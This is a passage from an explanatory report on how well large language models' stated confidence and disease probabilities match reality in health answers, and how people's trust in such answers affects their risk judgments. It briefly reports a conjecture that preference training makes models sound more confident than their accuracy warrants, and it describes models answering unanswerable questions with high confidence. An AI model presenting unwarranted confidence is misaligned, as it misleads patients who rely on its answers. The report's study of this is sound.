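Common diseases are more likely in a clinic, so a model that used base rates should do worse on rare ones there. The drop in the clinic version is therefore evidence against complete base-rate neglect. It doesn't show whether Claude gave the context the right weight, because the researchers supplied no prevalence figures and the prompts also changed the model's role and goal. A fairer test would change only the stated prevalence.

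In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the records of intensive-care patients and asked how likely each was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. Each prompt also included an earlier estimate, which the researchers set anywhere from 10% to 90% without changing the patient's data. Moving it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on average.

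The 26-point change could be too small or too large. Bayes' rule would have required the full 80 points if the earlier figure had been a true base rate and the new data had pointed neither way. But the figure was presented as the model's own previous judgment of the same patient, which perhaps deserved little weight once newer data had arrived. The finding is more worrying as a sign that the model is suggestible. In ordinary use, where the earlier estimate really was the model's own, seeing it made the new estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The same model also reacted more strongly to bad news than to good news. A marked worsening in breathing raised its estimate by 45 points, while a matching improvement lowered it by only 26.

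### Checking models against their own numbers

Another approach doesn't require knowing the correct base rate. Researchers ask a model for each input to Bayes' rule, calculate the answer those inputs imply, and compare it with the answer the model gives. Vitali and Banaji (2026) did this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeating an experiment that Cao and colleagues had run on people in 2019.

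The models were given a scenario in which a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They first estimated how likely it was that the man was the doctor. GPT-4o typically answered 73% and Claude 67%. They were then told that one of the two, sometimes the man and sometimes the woman, had recently performed surgery, and they estimated again. They also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery.

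In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Those estimates imply that whoever had operated was certainly the doctor, and the models' final estimates were close to that. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models reason in a nearly Bayesian way, though more rigidly than people, who allowed that some nurses might operate.

This is weaker evidence about base rates than it sounds. If nurses never operate, anyone who has operated must be the doctor, so a model that ignored the starting figure of 67% or 73% would give the same answer as one that used it. Suppose instead that a model had said 50% of doctors and 5% of nurses perform surgery. Learning that someone had operated would then multiply the odds that they were the doctor by ten. Starting from Claude's 67%, a man who had operated would have a 95% chance of being the doctor, and a woman who had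 operated would have an 83% chance. An experimenter could check whether the model's answers showed that gap.

The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers. All 210 of its final answers were 100% when it estimated the shares of doctors and nurses first, but its median final answer was 95% when it estimated them last. A model could also combine its own estimates correctly and still give a wrong answer, because the estimates themselves could be wrong.

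Vitali and Banaji then asked the models to judge an imaginary person who believed that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, Claude rated this belief 1 every time and GPT-4o typically rated it 2. The researchers call this hypocrisy because the models had just used the same kind of base rates. That charge seems too strong, because if nurses never operate, the man and the woman are equally certain to be doctors, and the imaginary person is wrong by the models' own figures. But the very low ratings suggest that models may tend not to endorse base rates that differ between men and women. Many medical base rates do differ this way, and nobody has tested whether this tendency affects health answers.

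### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

Everything so far concerned the chance of an event. Researchers usually measure the other quantity, answer confidence, in one of three ways.

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. The model gives a figure such as 90% with its answer, which is called its stated confidence. This works with any chatbot, but the figure is itself generated text and may not match how often the model is right.

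Token probability is more defensible as a measure of a model's confidence in its answer than as an estimate of the chance of disease, because it at least describes the model's own choice between "A" and "B". It can differ greatly from the confidence a model states. In one test, Llama 3 8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, while the tokens for its answers had an average probability of 28%. Companies don't always let outsiders see token probabilities.

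The third method is to ask the same question many times and count how many replies agree. If eight of ten name the same disease, the agreement is 80%. This catches answers that vary by chance, but a model can consistently repeat the same mistake. GPT-4's 100 replies about the urinary case agreed closely, with half of them between 90% and 95%, but the true figure was at most 8%. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that agreement reflects how a model behaves with one fixed prompt, and doesn't come from weighing rival diagnoses against the patient's symptoms.

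The same paper separates two reasons for doubt that look the same when expressed as a single percentage. A patient's symptoms may fit several diseases equally well, in which case more tests would help. Or the case may be unlike any the model has learned to handle, and then a doctor should take over.

### Expected calibration error

To compare models, researchers boil calibration down to one figure, the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups from 0% to 100%. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. Then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

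expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × gap in the group)

The imaginary chatbot with 340 checked answers had no gap in its 50% and 70% groups. In its 90% group, which held 200 answers, only 75% were right, a gap of 0.15. So its expected calibration error is

(40 ÷ 340 × 0) + (100 ÷ 340 × 0) + (200 ÷ 340 × 0.15) ≈ 0.088

On average, its confidence was off by about 9 percentage points. Zero would be perfect.

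A model can get a low score and still be useless for telling who is ill, as would a screening service that told every woman her risk was 1% when 1% of them had the disease. Gao and colleagues also used this measure for stated chances of disease. Llama 3 70B scored a very poor 0.77 on heart failure, but the score dropped to 0.01 when they added each patient's sex to the description. One extra word about a patient can't have taught the model to recognise heart failure, so it probably shifted the model's answers from very high percentages to ones near 11%, the share of patients who had it.

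### When the right answer is missing

Patients often leave out important details, so a model should be less confident when it has too little information. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five models, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues first added warnings to the questions, for example that some clinical details might be incomplete. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed much. The warnings were false and the questions still contained every detail, so confidence didn't need to fall, although the researchers see the lack of change as a failure to take uncertainty seriously. GPT-5 stated about 80% confidence throughout and was right 82% to 84% of the time, so its confidence was close to ideal.

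The researchers then removed the correct option and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place. Results for three of the models:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original questions | 83% | 78% | 50% |
| Average confidence on them | 81% | 91% | 99% |
| Chose "insufficient information" after the removal | 19% | 38% | 24% |
| Average confidence after the removal | 69% | 86% | 100% |
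| Wrong after the removal with over 80% confidence | 19% | 43% | 76% |

GPT-5 chose a wrong answer more often than GPT-4o but with much lower confidence, so a reader who saw the confidence figures would have had some warning. Mistral's confidence figures would have been no use as a warning.

Even this doesn't quite test how models handle missing information, because it removed the right answer from the list but kept all the patient's details. A model that worked out the diagnosis and couldn't find it on the list had no truthful option, because the information was sufficient. Deleting a key symptom or test result would be closer to what happens when a patient types a question.

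### Calibration in late 2026

Two studies tested GPT-6 Sol, a frontier OpenAI model, in September and October 2026: Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, and Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*. Both asked the model to give a probability for every option. Its calibration depended heavily on the questions:

| Questions | Number | Right | Average confidence | Expected calibration error |
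|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish specialist exams, rheumatology | 172 | 99.4% | 98.8% | about 0.015 |
| Difficult rheumatology cases | 52 | 76.9% | 81.4% | 0.074 |
| Difficult cases from medical journals | 915 | 82.4% | 90.8% | 0.084 |
| Research summaries (yes, no or maybe) | 500 | 78.2% | 92.3% | 0.141 |
| US-style exams, some unanswerable | 1,373 | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.146 |

On the difficult rheumatology cases, all 23 answers with a stated probability of 90% or more were correct. That is impressive, but with so few answers, the true accuracy could be as low as 86%. The cases also came from published reports, so most of them may have been in the model's training data.

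The poor result in the last row comes largely from 162 exam questions that nobody could answer, including 100 about an organ that doesn't exist. GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 14 of them. The other 148 account for most of its 237 mistakes on the whole exam, and it made about three quarters of all its mistakes with at least 90% confidence. On the 1,096 questions that had a normal answer, it was right 94.6% of the time.

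The same weakness appeared in other tests. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues gave the model 18 rheumatology cases where the answer options left out the correct diagnosis but included "None of the above", and it never chose that option. It also answered "maybe" for only about a quarter of 55 research summaries with inconclusive evidence.

Nobody had told the model that some questions might have no answer. In earlier research on the same exam, such a warning raised GPT-4o's rate of answering that it didn't know from under 4% to about half. Part of the overconfidence may therefore be learned from exams where every question has an answer, and a company could reduce it with one sentence of instructions.

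### Would it help to print the model's own number?

Showing a model's estimated probability of disease would help when the question resembles a textbook problem or when the model has been given the relevant figures. For a realistic patient, the estimate could mislead badly, as with the 95% for pneumonia. These results come from models that are now two or three years old, and no comparable test of a current model against research figures has appeared. Until one does, showing a published frequency with its source is safer than showing the model's own estimate.

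A model's stated probability may also leave out something the model has picked up. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and then, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Knowing the decision as well as the probability helped to predict who was ill, though only slightly with the strongest models. It wouldn't have helped if the probability had already captured everything relevant.

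A model's stated confidence in its answer is more promising. If GPT-6 Sol gives one diagnosis 60% and another 98%, a reader has good reason to trust the second more. But these percentages are least trustworthy on questions with no good answer, which patients often ask because they leave out details or assume something false. The tests were also all multiple-choice, whereas a chatbot's reply to a patient may make many claims over several paragraphs. A single percentage at the end couldn't show which claims it covered.

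A raw confidence figure under every health answer would probably mislead more often than it helped. It would be worth including for a narrow type of question if someone had checked the model's calibration on that type. Even then, the figure wouldn't be the chance that the man with the statin gets muscle pain.

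## Do confident AI answers make people ignore base rates?

Nobody has shown that they do, and there appears to be no published experiment that tests the whole idea. It is a chain of four steps. The man with the statin gets a reply that sounds sure. He thinks it is more likely to be correct than it really is. He then decides how risky the tablets are without knowing or asking how many people get sore muscles. After a year of such replies, he stops asking how common things are when he makes other decisions. Researchers have studied these steps separately, some much better than others:

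| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI answers sound surer than they should | Good, though mostly from older models |
| People overestimate how likely the answers are to be right | Good for exam and trivia questions, thinner for health |
| People then judge a risk without the base rate | Weak: one small experiment with a simple diagnostic program |
| The habit carries over to later decisions | Very weak: people repeat an AI's specific mistakes minutes later, but nobody has tested habits of reasoning |

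A chain of events can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If each of the four steps happened in 70% of the cases where the earlier ones had, all four would happen in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, of cases. All the harm may also come from the missing base rate rather than the confident tone, since a hesitant answer without a base rate gives the man no more to reason with than a confident one does.

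### Do people notice when a model is wrong?

The best evidence that people trust AI answers too much comes from exam and trivia questions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. Each of 301 people saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They didn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities.

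The team measured two gaps between models and readers. The calibration gap is the difference in their expected calibration error, where zero is perfect. The discrimination gap is about telling right answers from wrong ones. Take a right answer and a wrong answer at random, and see how often the right one gets the higher confidence. Guessing would achieve 50%. In the first experiments, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default:

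| Model and questions | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: readers | Right answer rated higher: model | Right answer rated higher: readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam | 0.10 | 0.26 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, exam | 0.15 | 0.29 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.14 | 0.17 | 78% | 59% |

Readers were much worse calibrated than the models on the exam questions, mainly because they were overconfident, though the gap was small on the trivia questions. But with all three models, readers were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. A person who expects 80% of a chatbot's answers to be right may be correct on average but have little idea which ones to doubt. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about an exam subject judged the answers no better than others did.

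Readers looked somewhat more overconfident than they would in ordinary use because the researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions that people saw, so anyone who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. This can't explain most of the overconfidence on the exam questions, where the selection lowered accuracy much less, from 63% to 55% for GPT-3.5 and from 51% to 50% for PaLM 2.

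The other 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and wording. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest replies. Chatbots often give longer answers than these to health questions, though we don't know whether people's confidence keeps rising with length.

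Readers were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated what would happen if a model's wording always matched its confidence, by keeping only the judgments where the two matched. Readers then rated the right answer above the wrong one 65% to 69% of the time, and their calibration error fell for all three models. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the team chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. But for GPT-3.5, the results averaged over all possible cut-offs were still better than those with the default explanations.

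Better wording could show people that an answer was doubtful but not which answer was right, and it didn't help them answer the exam questions themselves. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why a model would sound more confident than its own probabilities warrant. First, companies train models partly on which answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, a model writes its explanation after it has settled on an answer, so the explanation is likely to support that answer.

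There is less evidence about health answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants gave average trustworthiness ratings of 4.26 to accurate AI answers, 4.06 to inaccurate AI answers and 3.85 to doctors' answers. They therefore trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as doctors' answers. Accurate AI answers scored only 0.2 higher than inaccurate ones, a small difference given that individual ratings typically varied by about a full point.

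But a trust rating isn't a probability, and two people who both rate an answer 4 may disagree about how likely it is to be right. The participants also found the doctors' answers less complete than the accurate AI answers, so their trust ratings may partly reflect completeness.

People who know little about AI may trust it most. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, among participants who saw only a standard disclaimer, those who understood LLMs less trusted them more and felt surer about when to rely on them. But the researchers measured understanding with just two questions.

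These results all concern the chance that an answer is right. No participant had to estimate the chance of an illness or a side effect, so the results can't show whether over-trust leads to base-rate neglect.

### What happened when people consulted a chatbot

A much larger experiment tested what people do with AI health advice. In Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 adults in Britain imagined being the patient in medical scenarios ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They decided what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the rest to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of this control group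 used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose care about equally well but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

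In a short web summary, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The results support this for naming a condition, but not for deciding whether to see a doctor, where the groups did not differ measurably.

Some of the failures began with what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out important details, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also change the models' advice greatly. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar messages, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

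Information was also lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. A typical conversation contained two or three possible conditions, and 34% of the conditions mentioned were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at choosing among those mentioned.

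People may have picked badly partly because nobody told them how common each condition was, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants never estimated a probability, and the researchers didn't vary whether an answer included one. Someone who knew every base rate could still have picked badly because they left a symptom out of their first message.

The right course of action also doesn't always depend on which condition is most likely. Most headaches have a harmless cause, but a sudden and very severe one calls for emergency care because missing a brain bleed can be fatal. A participant could believe that a bleed was unlikely, name it as the reason for going to hospital, and answer both questions correctly.

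People in every group tended to underestimate how urgently they needed care. GPT-4o's users leaned slightly further towards urgent care than the control group, but the difference was too small to rely on. If chatbots made people forget how rare serious illness is, we might expect their users to overestimate the urgency, so these results count slightly against that worry, though only for the ten scenarios tested.

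One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", and the researchers thought two participants had judged the AI as if it were a person. This is the mechanism people worry about, but two people out of 1,298 can't show how often it happens. The many users who dropped a correct suggestion weren't accepting everything the chatbot wrote, though they may still have trusted its wrong suggestions too much.

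Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models might produce better questions and clearer explanations. The researchers doubt that better scores on medical tests alone would solve the problem, because the models they tested could already identify the relevant conditions.

### An AI that suggested dengue too often

Only one of these experiments directly studied base-rate neglect. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in Britain to decide whether imaginary patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease spread by mosquitoes. Participants first read that the cold is the most common human disease, that influenza is common and that dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. The patients' vague symptoms could occur with any of the three diseases.

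For each patient, participants made a choice, saw a diagnosis suggested by an AI program, and could then change their minds. They did this for 120 patients, 60 with each of two programs, in random order. The researchers had trained one program on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue, so the second program suggested dengue too often. Participants did not know about this difference.

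The researchers measured how the advice changed people's odds of choosing dengue over a cold. Seeing the balanced program's advice multiplied those odds by 0.79. The multiplier for the skewed program was twice as large, 0.79 × 2.00 = 1.58. The skewed program's advice therefore raised the odds by 58%, and the doubling refers only to the comparison between the two programs.

The change looks smaller as a share of all choices. These shares follow from the researchers' figures if we leave aside gradual changes over the session:

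| Program | Dengue choices before advice | Dengue choices after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | about 25% | about 22% |
| Skewed | about 25% | about 34% |

As the session went on, people also became more likely to choose dengue with the skewed program, even before they saw the advice for a new patient, and less likely to choose it with the balanced program. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that biased advice strengthened base-rate neglect and that balanced advice reduced it.

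That conclusion is doubtful. The researchers counted people as neglecting base rates if they chose the three diseases about equally often, so they found little neglect of dengue's rarity at the start. But people chose dengue for a quarter of the patients, even though they had read that Europe had seen only six locally acquired cases. If these had been ordinary patients in Europe with vague symptoms, hardly any should have had dengue.

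Dengue was more common among the study's patients than among ordinary patients, though. In the balanced half of the study, the three diseases were about equally common, and in the skewed half dengue was even more common. A participant who thought the researchers wouldn't ask about dengue if none of the patients had it would have been right. Counting choices therefore can't separate people who forgot that dengue is rare from people who correctly guessed that it was common in the study. Koehler raised the same problem with the older experiments.

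Another explanation for the drift towards dengue is that people were learning a base rate from the program. A person who sees "dengue" repeatedly may conclude that dengue is going around. That would be wrong for Europe, but it comes from paying attention to how often something happens. A doctor who trained on a dengue ward might make the same mistake. The remedy would be to correct the figure the person had learned, whereas someone who ignores base rates needs help using them.

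The participants also resisted the skewed program far more than its effect on dengue choices suggests. When their first choice was wrong and the program was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time on average with the balanced program, but only 12% of the time with the skewed one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the skewed program's bias and stopped listening. We would also expect this result if people remembered that dengue is rare and refused to accept it as a diagnosis. The researchers counted such refusals as failures to use good advice, because many of the imaginary patients did have dengue.

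The statistics are less certain than they look. The 46 people made 11,040 choices, counting those before and after advice, and the researchers' description suggests that they analyzed these as independent. Choices by the same person tend to be alike, so the margin of error is probably wider than reported. The team also changed its analysis after registering its plans, and it describes the base-rate results as exploratory. The researchers selected equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so both programs gave wrong advice half the time. People may treat a more accurate program differently.

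Even if we accept the results, we can learn little from them about confident language, because the programs gave only the name of a disease, without any explanation or stated confidence. A chatbot might have more influence because it gives reasons, or less because it mentions that dengue is rare in Europe. The researchers asked participants for probabilities from 0% to 100% before and after the advice, but left those answers out of the paper. Those answers would test base-rate neglect better than the choices do.

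### Do the effects last once the AI is gone?

People can pick up a mistake from an AI and keep making it without the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) invented a disease that people could diagnose from pictures of tissue. One group had to call a sample positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples, 50 of them correctly. It mislabelled all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which people could sort fairly easily by themselves.

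In the second experiment, 100 people saw the AI's labels and 99 worked alone. The first group misjudged 35% of the samples that the AI had mislabeled, compared with 6% for those working alone. After the researchers removed the AI, the first group still misjudged 18% of new samples of the same kind, compared with 5% for the others. In a third experiment, the error rate fell only slightly when the AI was removed, from 37% to 33%.

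The AI also influenced how people judged samples it had never labelled. When the two colours were equally common, so there was no right answer, people who had worked with the AI chose the category it had wrongly favoured more often than people who had not (58% compared with 43% of the time in the second experiment).

Vicente and Matute call the AI's influence long-term, but participants judged the unaided samples right after the aided ones, in the same session. Some people may have needed time to start looking carefully again. Others may have learned a wrong rule from the AI, which would explain the results for the equally mixed samples. The experiments don't show how long either effect lasts.

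People may follow an AI's bad advice even when they have a realistic view of how often it is wrong, because they can't or don't check the case in front of them. In a later experiment, reported in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 59 students did a similar task without being told how accurate the AI was. Afterwards, they estimated its error rate at 22% on average, when it was actually 17%. Yet they misjudged 29% of the samples it got wrong while its labels were visible, and 19% of similar ones afterwards.

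None of this shows that chatbots weaken the habit of asking for base rates. The students learned to misjudge a particular kind of picture. For the habit itself to weaken, the man with the statin would have to stop asking for base rates in situations that had nothing to do with statins or chatbots. Rebitschek and colleagues found a link between frequent chatbot use and less informative answers, but it came from a single survey, so it can't settle the question either.

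### Could AI answers make people better at using base rates?

An AI answer may also have the opposite effect, by giving people a base rate they wouldn't have found in a forum story. If the chatbot leaves it out, the reader can ask how many people out of 1,000 have the side effect on the drug and how many have the same problem on a placebo.

Trusting the chatbot too much could then help. Suppose a woman with a positive mammogram thinks her chance of cancer is 75%, and then reads the correct figure, 7.5%, in a chatbot's answer. If she gives her guess and the answer equal weight, her new estimate is about 41%. If she gives the answer 90% of the weight, her new estimate is 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 7.5%, or about 14%, which is much closer to the correct figure whether or not the chatbot deserved that much trust.

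Greater trust does harm when the figure is wrong, as it was in GPT-4's estimates for pneumonia and the chatbots' interpretations of "rare". So confident language may mostly increase the effect of whatever the answer contains, good or bad.

The dengue experiment supports the hopeful view about as well as it supports the worry. After advice from the balanced program, people chose dengue and influenza a little less often and the common cold more often, which is the right direction for real patients in Europe. If the program suggested the three diseases about equally often, people can't have made this shift just by copying it. They may have accepted its advice more readily when it suggested a common disease. If so, the advice prompted them to use the base rates they had read at the start. But this result has the same weaknesses as the one for the skewed program.

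The newer models' factual accuracy also counts in favour of AI answers. A chatbot that rejects vaccine myths, as the ones in the earlier test did, can correct a false belief about a risk without giving a number. The reader would no longer worry about a risk that doesn't exist, though they still wouldn't know how large the real risks are.

Whether AI helps or harms depends on what people would otherwise have read. Even a chatbot that only occasionally gave a number would be better than a stranger's story, but it would be worse than a good leaflet. In the medical-scenario experiment, people in the control group often used a national health website, so the chatbots were being compared with a strong alternative. If the control group had been limited to forum posts, the chatbot users might well have done better than them.

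There seems to be no experiment that randomly assigns people to read either a forum story or an AI answer and then asks them to estimate a health risk, so the hopeful view is as unproven as the worry. The hopeful view does assume a more direct mechanism, because it needs only that the answer contain a good figure and that people use it. Natural frequencies and icon arrays have helped people use figures from other sources.

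### Is a confident answer like an anecdote?

Like a stranger's story, an AI answer without numbers is a single piece of fluent text that leaves out how many people had the treatment and how many of them had the problem.

However, the evidence behind the stranger's post and the chatbot's sentence can be very different. The post describes one case. The chatbot's sentence may summarise large trials, in which case it deserves far more weight than any post. But it could be worded identically if it came from a handful of forum comments, as it can with Reddit Answers.

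In one respect this makes the AI answer harder to judge than the anecdote. Readers of the post know it describes one person, even if they don't discount it enough, but readers of the AI answer don't know whether to discount it at all. Asking a second chatbot may not settle the matter, because both may rely on the same trial or the same few posts, whereas two strangers who report sore legs are at least two separate cases.

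AI answers also lack much of what seems to make stories powerful. A typical answer has no character like the mother too tired to read to her daughter, and no sequence of events that suggests a cause. In the experiment on product reviews, people remembered a story far better than a statistic after a day. People might forget an AI answer with neither a story nor a striking number as quickly as they forgot the statistic, which would make a lasting effect on their reasoning less likely. The answer might also stay with them longer if they remember only the conclusion, such as "the chatbot said it was fine". We don't know, because the experiment didn't include AI answers.

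A chatbot can also produce a vivid story. If it illustrates a side effect with a patient's account, that account may have both the emotional pull of an anecdote and the apparent authority of a summary, a combination worth testing.

### How to test the whole chain

To find out whether confidence itself causes base-rate neglect, researchers would have to vary an answer's tone and its numbers separately. They could randomly give people one of four answers about a positive mammogram, and ask each person how many of 1,000 women with that result have cancer:

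| Answer | With the base rate | Without the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | "You can be certain of this: of 1,000 women screened, 10 have cancer..." | "You can be certain of this: most women with this result are fine." |
| Hesitant | "This may not be exact, but of 1,000 women screened, about 10 have cancer..." | "I'm not certain, but most women with this result are probably fine." |

The answers with the base rate would also give the test's accuracy, so that everyone who read them could work out the right figure. If confident wording made those readers' estimates worse, that would be evidence that confidence leads people to neglect a base rate they have. If the estimates depended only on whether the base rate was given, the problem would be the missing base rate, not the tone. If confident wording made people use the base rate more, the effect would be the opposite of the original worry.

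Two more groups would show whether it matters that the answer comes from AI. One would read the same words presented as a hospital leaflet, and the other would read a patient's story. Researchers should also ask each person how likely she thinks the answer is to be correct, separately from her estimate of the chance of cancer. Otherwise they couldn't tell a woman who misunderstood the risk from one who understood the answer but didn't believe it.

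To test for carry-over, the researchers would ask participants to make a decision about something else weeks later. Participants might read about a knee operation and choose which facts to look up before deciding. The researchers could then count how many looked up what share of patients get better with the operation and without it. People who had spent those weeks using a chatbot that never gave base rates might look this up less often than people whose chatbot always gave them.

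Researchers couldn't save money by replacing the participants with AI models. When Bean and colleagues tried this with their medical scenarios, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, almost twice as often as the real people did. The simulated patients also had trouble with different scenarios than real people.

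## Do confidence labels and warnings help users judge an AI answer?

Confidence labels and warnings often change how much people trust an answer, but they seldom help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In experiments, the displays that helped most either prompted people to check the answer themselves or relied on researchers already knowing which answers were wrong.

A company has several ways to show users how far to trust an answer. If the man with the statin asked about muscle pain, he might see one of these:

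| Display | Example |
|---|---|
| Hedged wording | "I'm not sure, but it seems that statins rarely cause muscle pain." |
| High or low label | "Low confidence" beneath the answer |
| Percentage | "Confidence: 85%" beneath the answer |
| Highlighted passages | The word "rarely" in red, because the model was unsure of it |
| Sources | Links to a trial or a hospital's website |
| General warning | "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen |

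The general warning is the same under every answer, while the other displays can change from one answer to the next.

### Lower trust and better judgment

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, distinguish two reasons why people fail to rely on AI appropriately. People may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or they may be unable to tell when its advice is better than their own judgment. A warning can make people follow the AI less without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

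Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. Accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one counts as a good decision. All the numbers are invented:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 63 of 70 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 66 |
| Warning that lowers all trust equally | 42 of 70 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 54 |
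| Warning that helps people spot errors | 63 of 70 (90%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 84 |

The warning that lowers all trust equally doesn't make anyone better at judging answers. It prevents 9 mistakes but makes people reject 21 right answers. It could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times (21 ÷ 9) as much harm as rejecting a right one. A wrong drug dose might easily do that much harm, while someone who rejects a right answer may lose only the few minutes it takes to look it up elsewhere.

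The totals also depend on how often the AI is right. If 50 of the 100 answers were right, there would be 50 good decisions with no warning and 50 with the warning that lowers all trust equally. Some researchers use AI answers that are right half the time, so that people's results improve only if they get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this makes the AI look less useful than it usually is.

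### "I'm not sure, but..."

An early experiment on hedged wording had encouraging results. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web. One group got no AI answers, while the others saw answers based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. For one of the groups that saw AI answers, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...".

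| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

People who saw the hedges accepted fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

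The researchers had placed the hedges at random, though, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other, and the hedges can't have shown people which answers to doubt. They probably worked by prompting people to check. Participants who saw "I'm not sure" on some answers reported doing their own web search for 34% of those answers and 23% of the rest. The people without AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, did about as well as those who saw the hedges. Hedging also made participants less willing to use the system in future.

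Hedges could help users more if they appeared only on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which an AI chose pieces by following a person's descriptions. The 210 participants judged recorded moves. When they saw only the AI's usual message, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. When the AI described each piece precisely and hedged only on wrong moves, they accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

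This shows what well-placed hedges could achieve, but the researchers already knew which moves were wrong when they placed them. They also placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified wrong moves only slightly better than chance. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges placed this way can do more harm than good.

The hedges that models add unprompted are a weak guide too. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If we treat a hedge as a medical test for wrong answers, these figures are its sensitivity and false-positive rate. About 44% of all answers in the study were wrong, compared with 64% of hedged answers.

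Now suppose a better chatbot hedges at the same rates but gets only 50 of every 1,000 answers wrong. It will hedge on about 12 of the wrong answers and 105 of the 950 right ones. Only 12 of the 117 hedged answers, or about 10%, will be wrong, and the other 38 wrong answers will have no hedge. A user who assumes that a hedged answer is probably wrong is neglecting the base rate, which is the share of all the chatbot's answers that are wrong.

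### High, low or 85%

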